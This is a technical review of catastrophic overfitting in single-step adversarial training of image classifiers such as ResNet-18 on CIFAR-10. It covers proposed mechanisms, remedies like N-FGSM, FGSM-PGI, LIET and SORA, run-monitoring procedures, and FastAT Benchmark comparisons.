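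$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},y)+\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)\Big],$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty itself contains gradients, the weight update has to differentiate through them, and training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone. By pass counting, that is roughly the price of PGD-5.

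GradAlign prevented collapse in their CIFAR-10 runs at budgets as large as 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Later results at 16/255 were mixed. Lin and colleagues saw no collapse with GradAlign and measured 27.9% accuracy under PGD-50, but all three GradAlign runs collapsed for Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. The penalty evidently does not work with every training set-up.

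The linearity account also gives a reason why random starts help. Wong and colleagues had attributed the benefit to more varied perturbations, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a lack of variety does not cause the collapse. When they ran PGD-10 training and pushed every pixel of the finished perturbation to −ε or +ε, the network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training.

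What a random start does do is shrink the perturbation. With step size α, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}.$$

At the recommended α = 1.25ε this comes to 0.89ε, or about seven levels when the budget is eight. At α = 2ε, the step size that failed for Wong and colleagues, it comes to exactly ε, so there is no shrinkage. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. If a random start helps only for that reason, plain FGSM with a step of seven levels should do as well, and it nearly did, with 45.4% robust accuracy against 45.6% for the random start. Plain FGSM with the full eight levels reached 36.4%. All three used early stopping.

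Shrinking the perturbation is one way to postpone a collapse, but strong noise can do it too. N-FGSM, a later method, draws noise from twice the budget and skips the final clipping, so its typical change is about 1.5ε if the noise and the step are unrelated. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, point out that it prevents collapse despite these larger perturbations. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, it reached 36.2% at ε = 12/255, where the ordinary random start ended at 0%.

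### Weak spots inside the budget

Kim and colleagues tested 100 points along the line from each image to its FGSM example. In a collapsed network, many images are classified correctly at both ends of this line but wrongly somewhere in between. FGSM's single step misses these errors, whereas PGD's smaller steps find them. Kim and colleagues measured distortion, the share of images correct at both ends that are misclassified somewhere in between. Distortion appeared in the epoch in which robustness collapsed, disappeared when the run recovered, and returned with the final collapse. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same weakness at shorter distances by cutting FGSM steps to 20% or 60% of their length. Longer steps caused more errors before the collapse, and shorter steps caused more afterwards.

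Kim and colleagues blame the fixed size of the training perturbation. Their remedy uses forward passes to test a few evenly spaced points on the line from the clean image to the single-step adversarial image, and trains on the point nearest the clean image that the network gets wrong. With three points, training took 3.9 hours, compared with 3.2 for single-step training from a random start and 4.5 for PGD-2. The network reached 32.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, below PGD-2 at 34.8% and PGD-7 at 39.4%. In a control run, every image in an epoch had the same reduced perturbation size, set to the average that the remedy had used in that epoch. That run still collapsed, so reducing the average size was not enough and the size had to suit each image.

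Training only at the edge of the budget cannot be the whole cause. In the PGD-10 experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, every pixel also moved by the full ε, but training did not collapse. PGD computed the gradient at several points inside the budget before it reached a corner, so a full-size step is dangerous when a single gradient determines its direction.

Lin and colleagues counted the training examples on which this single step goes wrong. They call an adversarial example abnormal if the attack has lowered its loss instead of raising it. With η as the random start and δ as the step, the condition is

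$$L(\theta,x+\eta+\delta,y) < L(\theta,x+\eta,y),$$

so the comparison is with the randomly shifted image and not with the clean one. Simple calculus connects abnormal examples to the weak spots. The step follows the sign of the gradient, so the loss must rise at first. If it ends lower than it began, it has peaked somewhere along the way, and if the peak is high enough, the network misclassifies the image there.

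In Lin and colleagues' run at ε = 16/255, a few abnormal examples existed well before the collapse. There were 19 times as many in the epoch of the collapse and about 66 times as many one epoch later. Leaving them out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, so training on them seems to speed up a process that has already begun. Lin and colleagues then added a penalty on the number of abnormal examples and on how much the attack on them changes the network's outputs. This raised robust accuracy at 16/255 from 0% to 23.9%, compared with 29.3% for PGD-10 training. Training time per epoch rose from 11.0 to 11.2 seconds. Penalising only the number of abnormal examples still gave 0% robust accuracy.

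### Shortcuts and triggers

High curvature explains why FGSM stops working, but not why training produces it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argued that observing training runs could not settle this, so they tried to cause a collapse deliberately. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image that depended only on the image's class, then trained with plain FGSM at ε = 4/255 and 6/255, where the original images cause no collapse. Robust accuracy fell to zero when the pattern was about as strong as ε. A much weaker pattern made no difference, and a much stronger one made the network robust because an attacker could not hide it.

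A pattern of that strength is enough to classify clean images but not to withstand an attack. Networks trained with PGD used both the pattern and the original image content. Networks trained with FGSM did too until they collapsed at about epoch 8, after which they relied on the pattern alone, like ordinarily trained networks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe the collapse as a shortcut. A strongly curved loss makes the training attack fail, and the network can then reach high accuracy using features that are easy to learn but not robust.

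A measurement on unmodified images fits this account. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* scored how much a network relies on robust features shared by several classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In a multi-step run, the score fell from 25.6 at peak robustness to 9.0 after 200 epochs. After a single-step collapse, it was 2.1.

Other studies have looked for the shortcut in the weights. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that the early layers of a ResNet-18 changed first and most. Their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input, nearly tripled. Deleting the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network cut accuracy under FGSM by 22 percentage points, but raised accuracy under PGD only to 2.65%. These weights therefore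 help the network resist FGSM, but removing them restores very little real robustness.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network by training it on images with a small added trigger. In their account, FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern specific to each class, which the network processes through a separate pathway and uses to predict the correct label. When they penalised features shared by perturbations within a class at ε = 16/255, the network finished training with 34.0% accuracy under PGD-10 instead of 0%. They also found that collapsed networks have outlier weights, which lie far from their layer's average. Penalising these outliers kept all three runs stable. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch also helped, but they report that the collapse tends to recur.

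The evidence for triggers is indirect. Many penalties unrelated to triggers also prevent collapse, so the success of a trigger-based penalty is weak evidence for the mechanism. Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbations for images of the same class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, whereas a strong shared trigger would be expected to make them more alike. The comparison with triggers has produced remedies that work, but the simpler shortcut account explains most of the same facts.

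### Weight drift

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracked the network's weights as training collapsed. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved two versions of the network every 100 batches, one with the current weights and one with their running average. Each update to the average kept 99.95% of the old average and added 0.05% of the new weights. Training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three seeds.

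Between two successive checkpoints, 100 batches apart, the current weights changed as follows:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. This is partly because the period was so short that the last 100 updates make up only about 5% of the average. But the difference also lasted over longer periods in earlier CIFAR-10 runs by several methods. Among 11 collapses in those runs, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four cases and did not collapse within the 100 epochs of training in the other seven.

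Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights $\bar w$ to the current weights $w$,

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1,$$

and recomputed the training attack at every point. Over 12 pairs of checkpoints, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path. On the paths that led to collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly in the last part of the path. The collapsed weights did not even have a lower training loss. Pan concludes that the network drifts sideways in a direction that hardly affects the loss, so that nothing in training pulls it back.

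The path may be less flat than the 7.5% change in loss suggests, because Pan trained with label smoothing, which raises the minimum loss by setting the target probability for the correct class well below 100%. With a smoothing of 0.4 and ten classes, the usual formula gives a minimum loss of about 1.4, and uniform guessing gives 2.3. At a loss of 1.9, a 7.5% change covers about a sixth of that range. Pan's explanation of why the average resists the drift is also informal, and the experiments support it better than the argument does.

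The validation images that the network had classified robustly became vulnerable at different times, 16% of them at least 100 batches before the median image. These early failures were mostly images on which the network, before it collapsed, had a small margin between the correct class and the next. In a second, independently trained network, images became vulnerable in a similar order.

### Resetting to the averaged weights

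If the average stays robust while the current weights drift, a developer can go back to it. Pan's rule uses accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images, measured at the end of every epoch:

1. Record the best value so far for the current weights.
2. If the latest value is more than eight percentage points below the best, replace the current weights with their running average and carry on training.
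3. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and allow no more than five in total.

The eight-point threshold lies between the drops seen in healthy training and those seen in collapse. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first abnormal epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. A slightly higher threshold can react too late. With one seed, the eight-point rule caught the first abnormal epoch, and the run ended at 50.61% under AutoAttack. When the threshold was ten points, the same run was identical through epoch 18, but the rule reacted one epoch later, after the average had deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

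Pan also reset this seed to the averaged weights at epoch 18 without any detection, and it finished at 49.99%. The averaged weights are therefore what recovers the run, and the threshold only determines when to reset. Continuously pulling the weights towards their average worked less well. A gentle pull failed on one seed of five, and a pull 2.5 times as strong ruined the one run it was tried on.

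The rule does not rescue plain FGSM training, the method in which Pan measured the drift. In that method the average follows the current weights, and the run with resets ended at 38.34%, no better than using the averaged weights alone. The results above come from a different base method, which adds loss terms that keep the outputs for clean and adversarial images close together. That method needs three forward passes per update and, without the rule, collapsed on two of four seeds.

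None of the four seeds collapsed with the rule, but Pan calculates that this result is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The evidence for the reset itself is even weaker, because it occurred on only one of the four seeds. Another seed that had collapsed without the rule finished normally with it, even though no reset took place. This is probably because small changes to the code can, as Pan notes, alter the random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse.

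The rule would not have detected one of the collapses that occurred in training without it. Accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images stayed at 59.2%, while accuracy on the test images was 25.6% under PGD-50 and below 8% under AutoAttack. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack also looked normal.

### Which explanations compete

Most of these accounts describe the same event at different levels. Poor gradient alignment, weak spots inside the perturbation budget and abnormal examples are all signs that the loss function curves too much for a single step. Pan's weight drift is the network moving into that state, where it loses the features shared between classes that it had used to classify.

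Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe the weights as being pulled towards easy features, whereas Pan describes them as drifting with almost no force behind them. The pull is the more convincing explanation for plain FGSM, because accuracy on FGSM examples doubled during the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion logged, a large gain on the task the network was training for. Pan also attributes the failure of resets in plain FGSM to a persistent bias in the drift, which a pull would produce. Undirected drift remains plausible for methods with extra loss terms that suppress the bias.

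The studies also found the damage in different places. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* found the greatest distortion in early layers at ε = 16/255, while Pan found the largest weight changes in late layers at 8/255. The measures differ, and late layers have more weights to change, so both findings can be right. Neither study found a part of the network that could be repaired on its own. When Pan restored the most changed layers to their earlier weights, accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 4.3% to only 13.3%, far below the original 40.9%. A developer whose run has collapsed should therefore restore an earlier checkpoint of the whole network.

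### Monitoring a run

*SORA* groups the many published remedies by strategy, such as added noise or adaptive step sizes. Training still needs monitoring whichever remedy is used. The following procedure combines the checks that worked in these studies.

1. **Set aside about 1,000 images.** Use the same images and the same random starting points for every check, so that changes in the log come from the network. Li and colleagues instead drew a new validation batch every 20 batches and reacted to a drop of ten points. With 128 images per batch and robust accuracy near 45%, chance alone produces a drop that large in about one check in 20.

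2. **After every epoch, log clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM and PGD-10.** For CIFAR-10, this costs about 10,000 attack passes over single images, compared with about 100,000 passes for an epoch of single-step training. Log the averaged weights as well. If the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations with stored statistics, recompute those statistics first. Without this step, Pan's averaged networks performed no better than chance.

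3. **Every 50 batches, run PGD-10 on one fixed batch.** This adds roughly another 10% to training time. Log the cosine between the single-step perturbation and the PGD perturbation too. In Pan's runs it fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, a decline that per-epoch logs missed.

4. **Do not replace PGD-10 with a three-step attack.** During the collapse, accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% in Pan's measurements while accuracy under PGD-10 fell. This is gradient masking: the loss around many images had become too flat for a short attack to make progress. A log based on PGD-3 or FGSM would have shown the network becoming more robust.

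5. **Save the weights at every check and react to a drop of about eight points.** That threshold suited Pan's method and may need adjusting for another, using the normal fluctuations of a healthy run. A gap between FGSM and PGD-10 is not an alarm in itself, since gaps of 15 points occur in healthy runs. FGSM accuracy above clean accuracy is a clear sign of collapse.

There are three ways to respond to an alarm. The simplest is to stop training and keep the last robust weights. Wong and colleagues saved two failing runs this way, with 38.9% and 40.4% robust accuracy instead of 0%, but clean accuracy was only about 71%, compared with 83.8% in their successful run. Li and colleagues switched to PGD-10 training for 20 batches at a time until robustness returned, which worked even for plain FGSM without a random start. Resetting to the averaged weights takes less compute, but makes sense only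 if the log shows that they are still robust.

The finished network then needs a PGD-50 test on images not used in these decisions, because a collapse doesn't always lower validation accuracy. Pan's validation checks missed one collapse, in which clean test accuracy was 92.6%, compared with about 80% in healthy runs of the same method. A sudden rise in clean accuracy of that size is a reason to test again before using the network.

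## Choosing a fast training method

A developer can reduce the risk of collapse before training starts by choosing a better method than plain FGSM. Most alternatives keep single-step training but change either where the attack starts, how far it moves each pixel, or what loss the network trains on. The published results come from different networks and training schedules, so Pan and Yao retrained more than twenty methods under one protocol, the FastAT Benchmark. It is the fairest comparison available, but it leaves out some recent methods, and its rankings differ between datasets.

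### Stronger noise without clipping

N-FGSM comes from de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, in *Make Some Noise*. It treats noise as data augmentation, separate from the attack:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = x + \eta,\quad \eta \sim \text{Uniform}(-2\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x_{\text{aug}} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_{\text{aug}}, y)\big).$$

N-FGSM doubles the noise range of the usual random start and leaves out the clipping, so with a budget of eight levels, a pixel value can move by up to 24.

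At this noise level, clipping would undo much of the attack. Suppose the noise raises a pixel value by 12 levels and the gradient step adds another 8. Clipping cuts the total from 20 to 8, but it would also cut the noise alone to 8, so the gradient step has no effect. Clipping removes half of the step on average across all noise values between −16 and 16. When de Jorge and colleagues clipped the perturbations, these came closer to pure noise and robust accuracy fell.

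A longer step needs stronger noise. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% accuracy under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10, but a step of 1.5ε gave 0%. Without noise, training collapsed even with large steps. The noise reduces clean accuracy only slightly.

N-FGSM's default settings worked in most experiments, and the exceptions were all at large budgets. For example, a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255 needed noise of 4ε. By contrast, GradAlign, which penalises poorly aligned gradients, needed a new setting for every budget. However, N-FGSM does not prevent robust overfitting. On a long schedule, its robust accuracy peaked at 48.5% and fell to 36.6% by the end, while a 30-epoch run ended at 48.1%.

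### Starts carried over from earlier training

FGSM-PGI starts each attack from a perturbation left over from earlier in training instead of a random one. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, compared the attacks that different methods produce during training. Plain FGSM attacks suddenly stopped fooling the network at epoch 20, and FGSM attacks with a random start did so at epoch 74. PGD-2 training ran for 110 epochs without this failure. PGD-2 is much like FGSM from an adversarial starting point, but it needs an additional gradient to find that point. FGSM-PGI avoids computing this gradient by reusing old perturbations.

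The version that worked best keeps two records for every training image: a starting change $\eta$ and a running sum $m$ of past gradient signs. In epoch t it computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
g &= \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta_t, y)\big), & \delta &= \Pi(\eta_t + \alpha g),\\
m_{t+1} &= \mu\, m_t + g, & \eta_{t+1} &= \Pi\big(\eta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big),
\end{aligned}
$$

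where μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. The network trains on x + δ, and $\eta_{t+1}$ becomes the start for the same image in the next epoch. In tests by Jia and colleagues, this version reached 49.0% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Starting from the image's previous perturbation gave 47.9%, and starting from the previous batch's perturbations gave 47.5%.

FGSM-PGI also adds a penalty to the loss,

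$$\lambda\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x+\eta_t)\|_2^2,$$

where f is the network's output. It pushes the network to give similar answers at the start and the end of the attack, which keeps the function smooth between them.

FGSM-PGI needs extra memory in proportion to the size of the dataset. It stores two 32-bit numbers for every pixel value, which takes about 1.2 GB for 49,000 CIFAR-10 images. This is close to the benchmark result, where FGSM-PGI used 1.1 GB more than training from a random start. A smaller network would not reduce this extra memory, which depends only on the images.

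### Penalties on inconsistent outputs

Other methods compare the network's outputs for the clean image and the adversarial one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, write the general form as

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 .$$

GAT, from 2020, uses a two-term training loss. The first term trains the model to classify the clean image correctly, and the second penalises the Euclidean distance between the model's outputs for the clean and attacked images. GAT also adds a similar distance term to the loss that the attack maximises, which makes the attack stronger.

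NuAT, from 2021, stacks the output differences of all images in a batch into a matrix and penalises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. With two images and two classes, if the attack changes both outputs by (1, −1), the singular values are 2 and 0, and the nuclear norm is 2. If it changes one output by (1, −1) and the other by (1, 1), the singular values are both 1.41, and the norm rises to 2.83. The sum of squared differences is 4 in both cases. NuAT therefore penalises changes that point in many directions more heavily than equally large changes that point in one. Pan, whose own method borrows this term, wrongly describes it as a penalty on differences concentrated in a few directions.

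The penalties in GAT and NuAT require the model's output for the clean image as well as for the start and end of the attack. This means three forward passes instead of two, which is consistent with the benchmark, where both methods took about 1.5 times as long as training with a random-start attack.

Penalties and noise can complement each other. At ε = 10/255 on CIFAR-10, de Jorge and colleagues measured 41.6% accuracy under PGD-50 for N-FGSM, 43.3% for GAT and 45.0% for N-FGSM with GAT's penalty. At larger budgets, GAT and NuAT collapsed when trained with their own weaker noise, but not when trained with N-FGSM's.

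### Removing label information

A single-step attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can contain information about the label. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) tested this by assigning each image a random label, computing the FGSM perturbation for that label, and measuring how often the network then predicted it. The study argues that perturbations do contain label information and that this information eventually dominates the network's predictions. A network in this state can do well on its training examples while making little use of the image.

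LIET, which Pan, Yao and two colleagues introduced in 2025, aims to remove this label information during training. In the benchmark it used 1.40 GB, about as much as training from a random start, so it avoids the large per-image records of FGSM-PGI. On CIFAR-10, training with LIET took 37% longer than training from a random start.

### Adapting the norm

FGSM moves every pixel value by the same amount, even where the gradient is close to zero and its sign means little. Mehouachi and Jabari, in *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, blame collapse on the combination of this rule with concentrated gradients, in which a few pixels account for most of the slope. Their method gives pixels with small gradients a smaller step:

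$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\left|\frac{g}{\|g\|_q}\right|^{q-1}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1 .$$

Here g is the gradient, and p sets the norm that limits the perturbation. As p grows towards infinity, q approaches 1 and the formula becomes FGSM. At p = 2, the step is proportional to the gradient.

The method chooses p separately for each image. It measures how many of the image's d values contribute to the gradient using the participation ratio,

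$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2,$$

which equals d if all components are the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}$, so a concentrated gradient means that FGSM points far away from it. The method lowers p just enough to shrink this angle by a chosen fraction β, usually between 1% and 10%. The formula for q is

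$$q = 1 + \frac{\tau\sqrt{d/\mathrm{PR}_1}-1}{\Delta H},$$

where τ is the cosine of the reduced angle. The entropy gap ΔH comes from each pixel value's share of the total absolute gradient: it is the average of the logarithms of these shares weighted by the shares themselves, minus their plain average.

For a gradient of (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the participation ratio is 1.64 out of 4 and the angle is 50 degrees. With β = 10%, the formula gives p ≈ 13. For a budget of eight levels, FGSM moves all four values by eight, while the adapted step moves the first by 7.9 and the others by 6.5.

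*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the fuller account of the method, reports that no fixed p worked everywhere. Training with p = 2 or 4 was stable but gave only 20% to 40% robust accuracy, while p of 32 or more eventually led to collapse. The adaptive version did not collapse, even over 200 epochs. On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, a ResNet-50 trained with it reached 19.8% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 17.1% for N-FGSM and 0.1% for plain FGSM.

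Lowering p also weakens the attack, so some of the benefit may come from smaller perturbations, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion found for random starts. At p = 32, the root-mean-square change to a CIFAR-10 image cannot exceed 0.78ε. The method adds only 2% to FGSM's training time under the FastAT protocol. However, its best result on CIFAR-10, 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, required a noisy start and a consistency term in addition to the change of norm.

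### Adapting the step size

*SORA* begins by examining how accurate a collapsed network is at different attack strengths. A network trained with FGSM at 8/255 still classified most images correctly when the attack moved them by 6/255 along the gradient's sign, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. When images were moved in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. *SORA* calls this pattern epsilon overfitting and, like Kim and colleagues, attributes it to the fixed size of the training attack.

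Their warning signal, PertAlign, compares the gradients at the start and end of the attack:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta+\delta, y)\big).$$

PertAlign, like the alignment that GradAlign measures, drops towards zero as the loss surface becomes more curved. For a small step of size α, its shortfall from 1 grows with α² and with how strongly the curvature turns the gradient away from its original direction. GradAlign has to compute a gradient at an extra random point, whereas PertAlign needs only gradients that single-step training already computes, provided backpropagation for the weight update continues to the input pixels.

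In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. That is an eighth of an epoch at 128 images per batch, so PertAlign is useful only if the training code checks it continuously and reacts automatically. GradAlign began to fall at the same time, so PertAlign's main advantage is that it takes little compute.

SORA uses the same two gradients to set the step size. Let g be the gradient at the start, p its sign and H the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss is quadratic along the step, then

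$$L(x+\alpha p) = L(x) + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^\top H p .$$

When the last term is negative, the loss peaks at $\alpha^* = -\|g\|_1 / (p^\top H p)$. Computing H would be far too expensive, but the gradient g′ after a step of size α contains the necessary information, because $p^\top g' = \|g\|_1 + \alpha\, p^\top H p$. Substituting gives

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - v}, \qquad v = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

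The formula gives the correct step size for a loss that changes by δ − 10δ². A full step of 0.1 leaves this loss unchanged. The gradient is 1 at the start and −1 after the full step, so v = −1 and α* = 0.1/2 = 0.05, which is where the loss peaks.

SORA departs from the exact formula for the sake of stability. It replaces the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the result at 2ε. If v is 0, the limit is about five levels, and if v is 0.5, about ten. Once v reaches 0.68, the limit is the full 16 levels for a budget of eight. One update works like this:

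1. Add uniform noise between −ε and ε to each image and compute the gradient g.
2. Draw a separate step size for every pixel value, uniformly between 0 and α*, and move the value in the direction of the gradient's sign. Clip only to the valid pixel range, not to the budget.
3. Run the network on the result, backpropagate to both weights and pixels, and update the weights.
4. Set α* for the next batch from a running average of v, then add the new v to that average with a weight of 5%.

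The step size for each batch depends on gradients from earlier batches. This saves computation but relies on the loss having similar curvature across images.

On CIFAR-10, the limit stayed at its cap after the first few batches, so the adaptive rule had little effect. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures, the limit kept changing. An ablation on PathMNIST, which removed one component at a time, supports the adaptive step. The full method reached 45.6% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 17.2% without adaptation, 34.1% with clamped step sizes, and 45.4% without random sampling of step sizes.

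SORA applies one limit to all images because its developers regard collapse as a problem of the whole network. Zhao and colleagues found that the risk of collapse differs greatly between images. When they raised the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 for a quarter of each batch at a time, training was prone to collapse if the network classified those images with low confidence, but could remain stable if it classified them with high confidence. In another test, they lowered the budget to 4/255 for the 1/32 of each batch classified with the least confidence, which raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and PGD accuracy by 0.5. Adjusting the step for each image may therefore help when combined with SORA's shared limit, though none of these studies tested the combination.

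### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao ran each training method three times with different random seeds. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. Every run lasted 100 epochs at ε = 8/255 with batches of 128 images and no extra training data. They kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on separate validation images.

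The CIFAR-10 results for eight methods are below. The spread is the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy over the three runs, in percentage points. FGSM-RS-CS trains from a random start and adds a component meant to make training converge more smoothly.

| Method | AutoAttack accuracy | Spread | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 0.15 | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB |
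| NuAT | 50.10% | 0.18 | 2,937 s | 1.90 GB |
| LIET | 49.99% | 0.15 | 2,605 s | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 0.08 | 2,647 s | 2.54 GB |
| GAT | 49.15% | 0.15 | 2,876 s | 1.90 GB |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 0.38 | 1,824 s | 1.95 GB |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 0.41 | 1,941 s | 1.39 GB |
| Random start | 43.09% | 5.33 | 1,902 s | 1.39 GB |

LIET came within half a point of averaged PGD training in 37% of the time. NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI differ by about 0.1 points, which is no more than the spread between runs, so the table is not enough to rank them. Small differences in time also mean little, since plain FGSM took 1,996 seconds, longer than training from a random start, although it requires slightly less computation.

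The ranking also depends on the attack used for evaluation. Under PGD-50, the single-step method LIET reached 55.97% and averaged PGD training reached 54.17%, but their order was reversed under AutoAttack.

Pan has since reported a score of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 under the same protocol, 0.46 points higher than LIET. The method combines a nuclear-norm penalty, a squared-distance penalty and the rule that resets the weights to their average. A run took 1.05 hours, about 45% longer than LIET.

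### Where the rankings change

CIFAR-10 results are a poor guide to how some of these methods perform on harder datasets:

| Method | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, time | Tiny-ImageNet, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 26.90% | 19.77% | 28,573 s | 4.56 GB |
| LIET | 26.64% | 19.88% | 11,463 s | 4.61 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 26.29% | 19.55% | 11,200 s | 18.57 GB |
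| FGSM-RS-CS | 26.20% | 18.74% | 10,000 s | 6.64 GB |
| N-FGSM | 24.86% | 18.79% | 8,163 s | 4.56 GB |
| GAT | 22.06% | 11.33% | 14,383 s | 6.57 GB |
| NuAT | 14.41% | 10.20% | 15,309 s | 6.58 GB |

NuAT is the best fast method on CIFAR-10 but the worst in this table. On CIFAR-100, its AutoAttack accuracy varied by 3.3 points between runs. Its accuracy there was 25.4% under PGD-10 but only 14.4% under AutoAttack, a gap that suggests gradient masking. On Tiny-ImageNet, its three runs were all poor and differed by at most 0.4 points, so a new seed would not have helped.

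The strength of the nuclear-norm penalty is a likely cause of NuAT's poor result. Pan varied it in his own method on CIFAR-100. A weight of 4.0, which worked on CIFAR-10, gave 11.2% robust accuracy. A weight of 2.0 gave 25.5%, and 1.25 with a stronger squared-distance penalty gave 27.2%. NuAT might recover with similar tuning, but five CIFAR-10 runs at its speed take about twice as long as one run of averaged PGD training.

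FGSM-PGI stays accurate on Tiny-ImageNet but needs 18.57 GB of GPU memory, four times as much as LIET. It stores records for every pixel value in the training set, and Tiny-ImageNet has about eight times as many as CIFAR-10. Keeping the records in ordinary memory would avoid the GPU's memory limit but require transferring data for every batch.

In SORA's tests, the gap between SORA and N-FGSM was much larger on PathMNIST than on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On PathMNIST, a ResNet-18 variant at ε = 8/255 reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with SORA, but only 1.90% with N-FGSM and 1.89% with Lin and colleagues' penalty on abnormal adversarial examples. On ImageNet-100, SORA reached 18.6% and N-FGSM reached 15.5%.

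SORA's developers ran it with the same settings on every dataset and ran the competing methods with the single best configuration from earlier work. They also searched for better settings for some of the competing methods, but either found none that worked on PathMNIST or found settings that performed much worse on other datasets, such as CIFAR-10. Someone who trains on only one dataset might accept that trade-off. The comparison leaves out LIET and FGSM-PGI, so it does not show that SORA would beat the strongest methods in the FastAT Benchmark.

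### How much weight the comparison can bear

The fair multi-step reference is PGD training with weight averaging, because Pan and Yao also used averaging for the single-step methods. Without it, PGD reached only 44.33% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and most of the single-step methods beat it. With averaging, no fast method in the original benchmark beat PGD on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and LIET led it by 0.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

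A small spread does not mean that training was stable. Plain FGSM averaged 37.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a spread of only 0.30 points, yet all three of Pan's runs of it under the same protocol collapsed. The benchmark reports results from the best checkpoint, so an early collapse appears as mediocre accuracy and a late one may not appear at all. Three runs are also too few to rule out frequent failures.

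Pan and Yao have a stake in the result, because they also helped to devise LIET and three other methods in the benchmark, all of which scored above 49% on CIFAR-10. They published their code and settings, so others can check the comparison. Zhao and colleagues' results are a partial check, although they come from a different schedule. Zhao and colleagues report 44.5% for N-FGSM, 43.9% for GradAlign and 47.7% for GAT, which is 1.5 to 4.1 points below the benchmark. Training from a random start scored almost the same in both, at 42.8% and 43.1%. Differences of a point or two between methods can therefore easily depend on the protocol.

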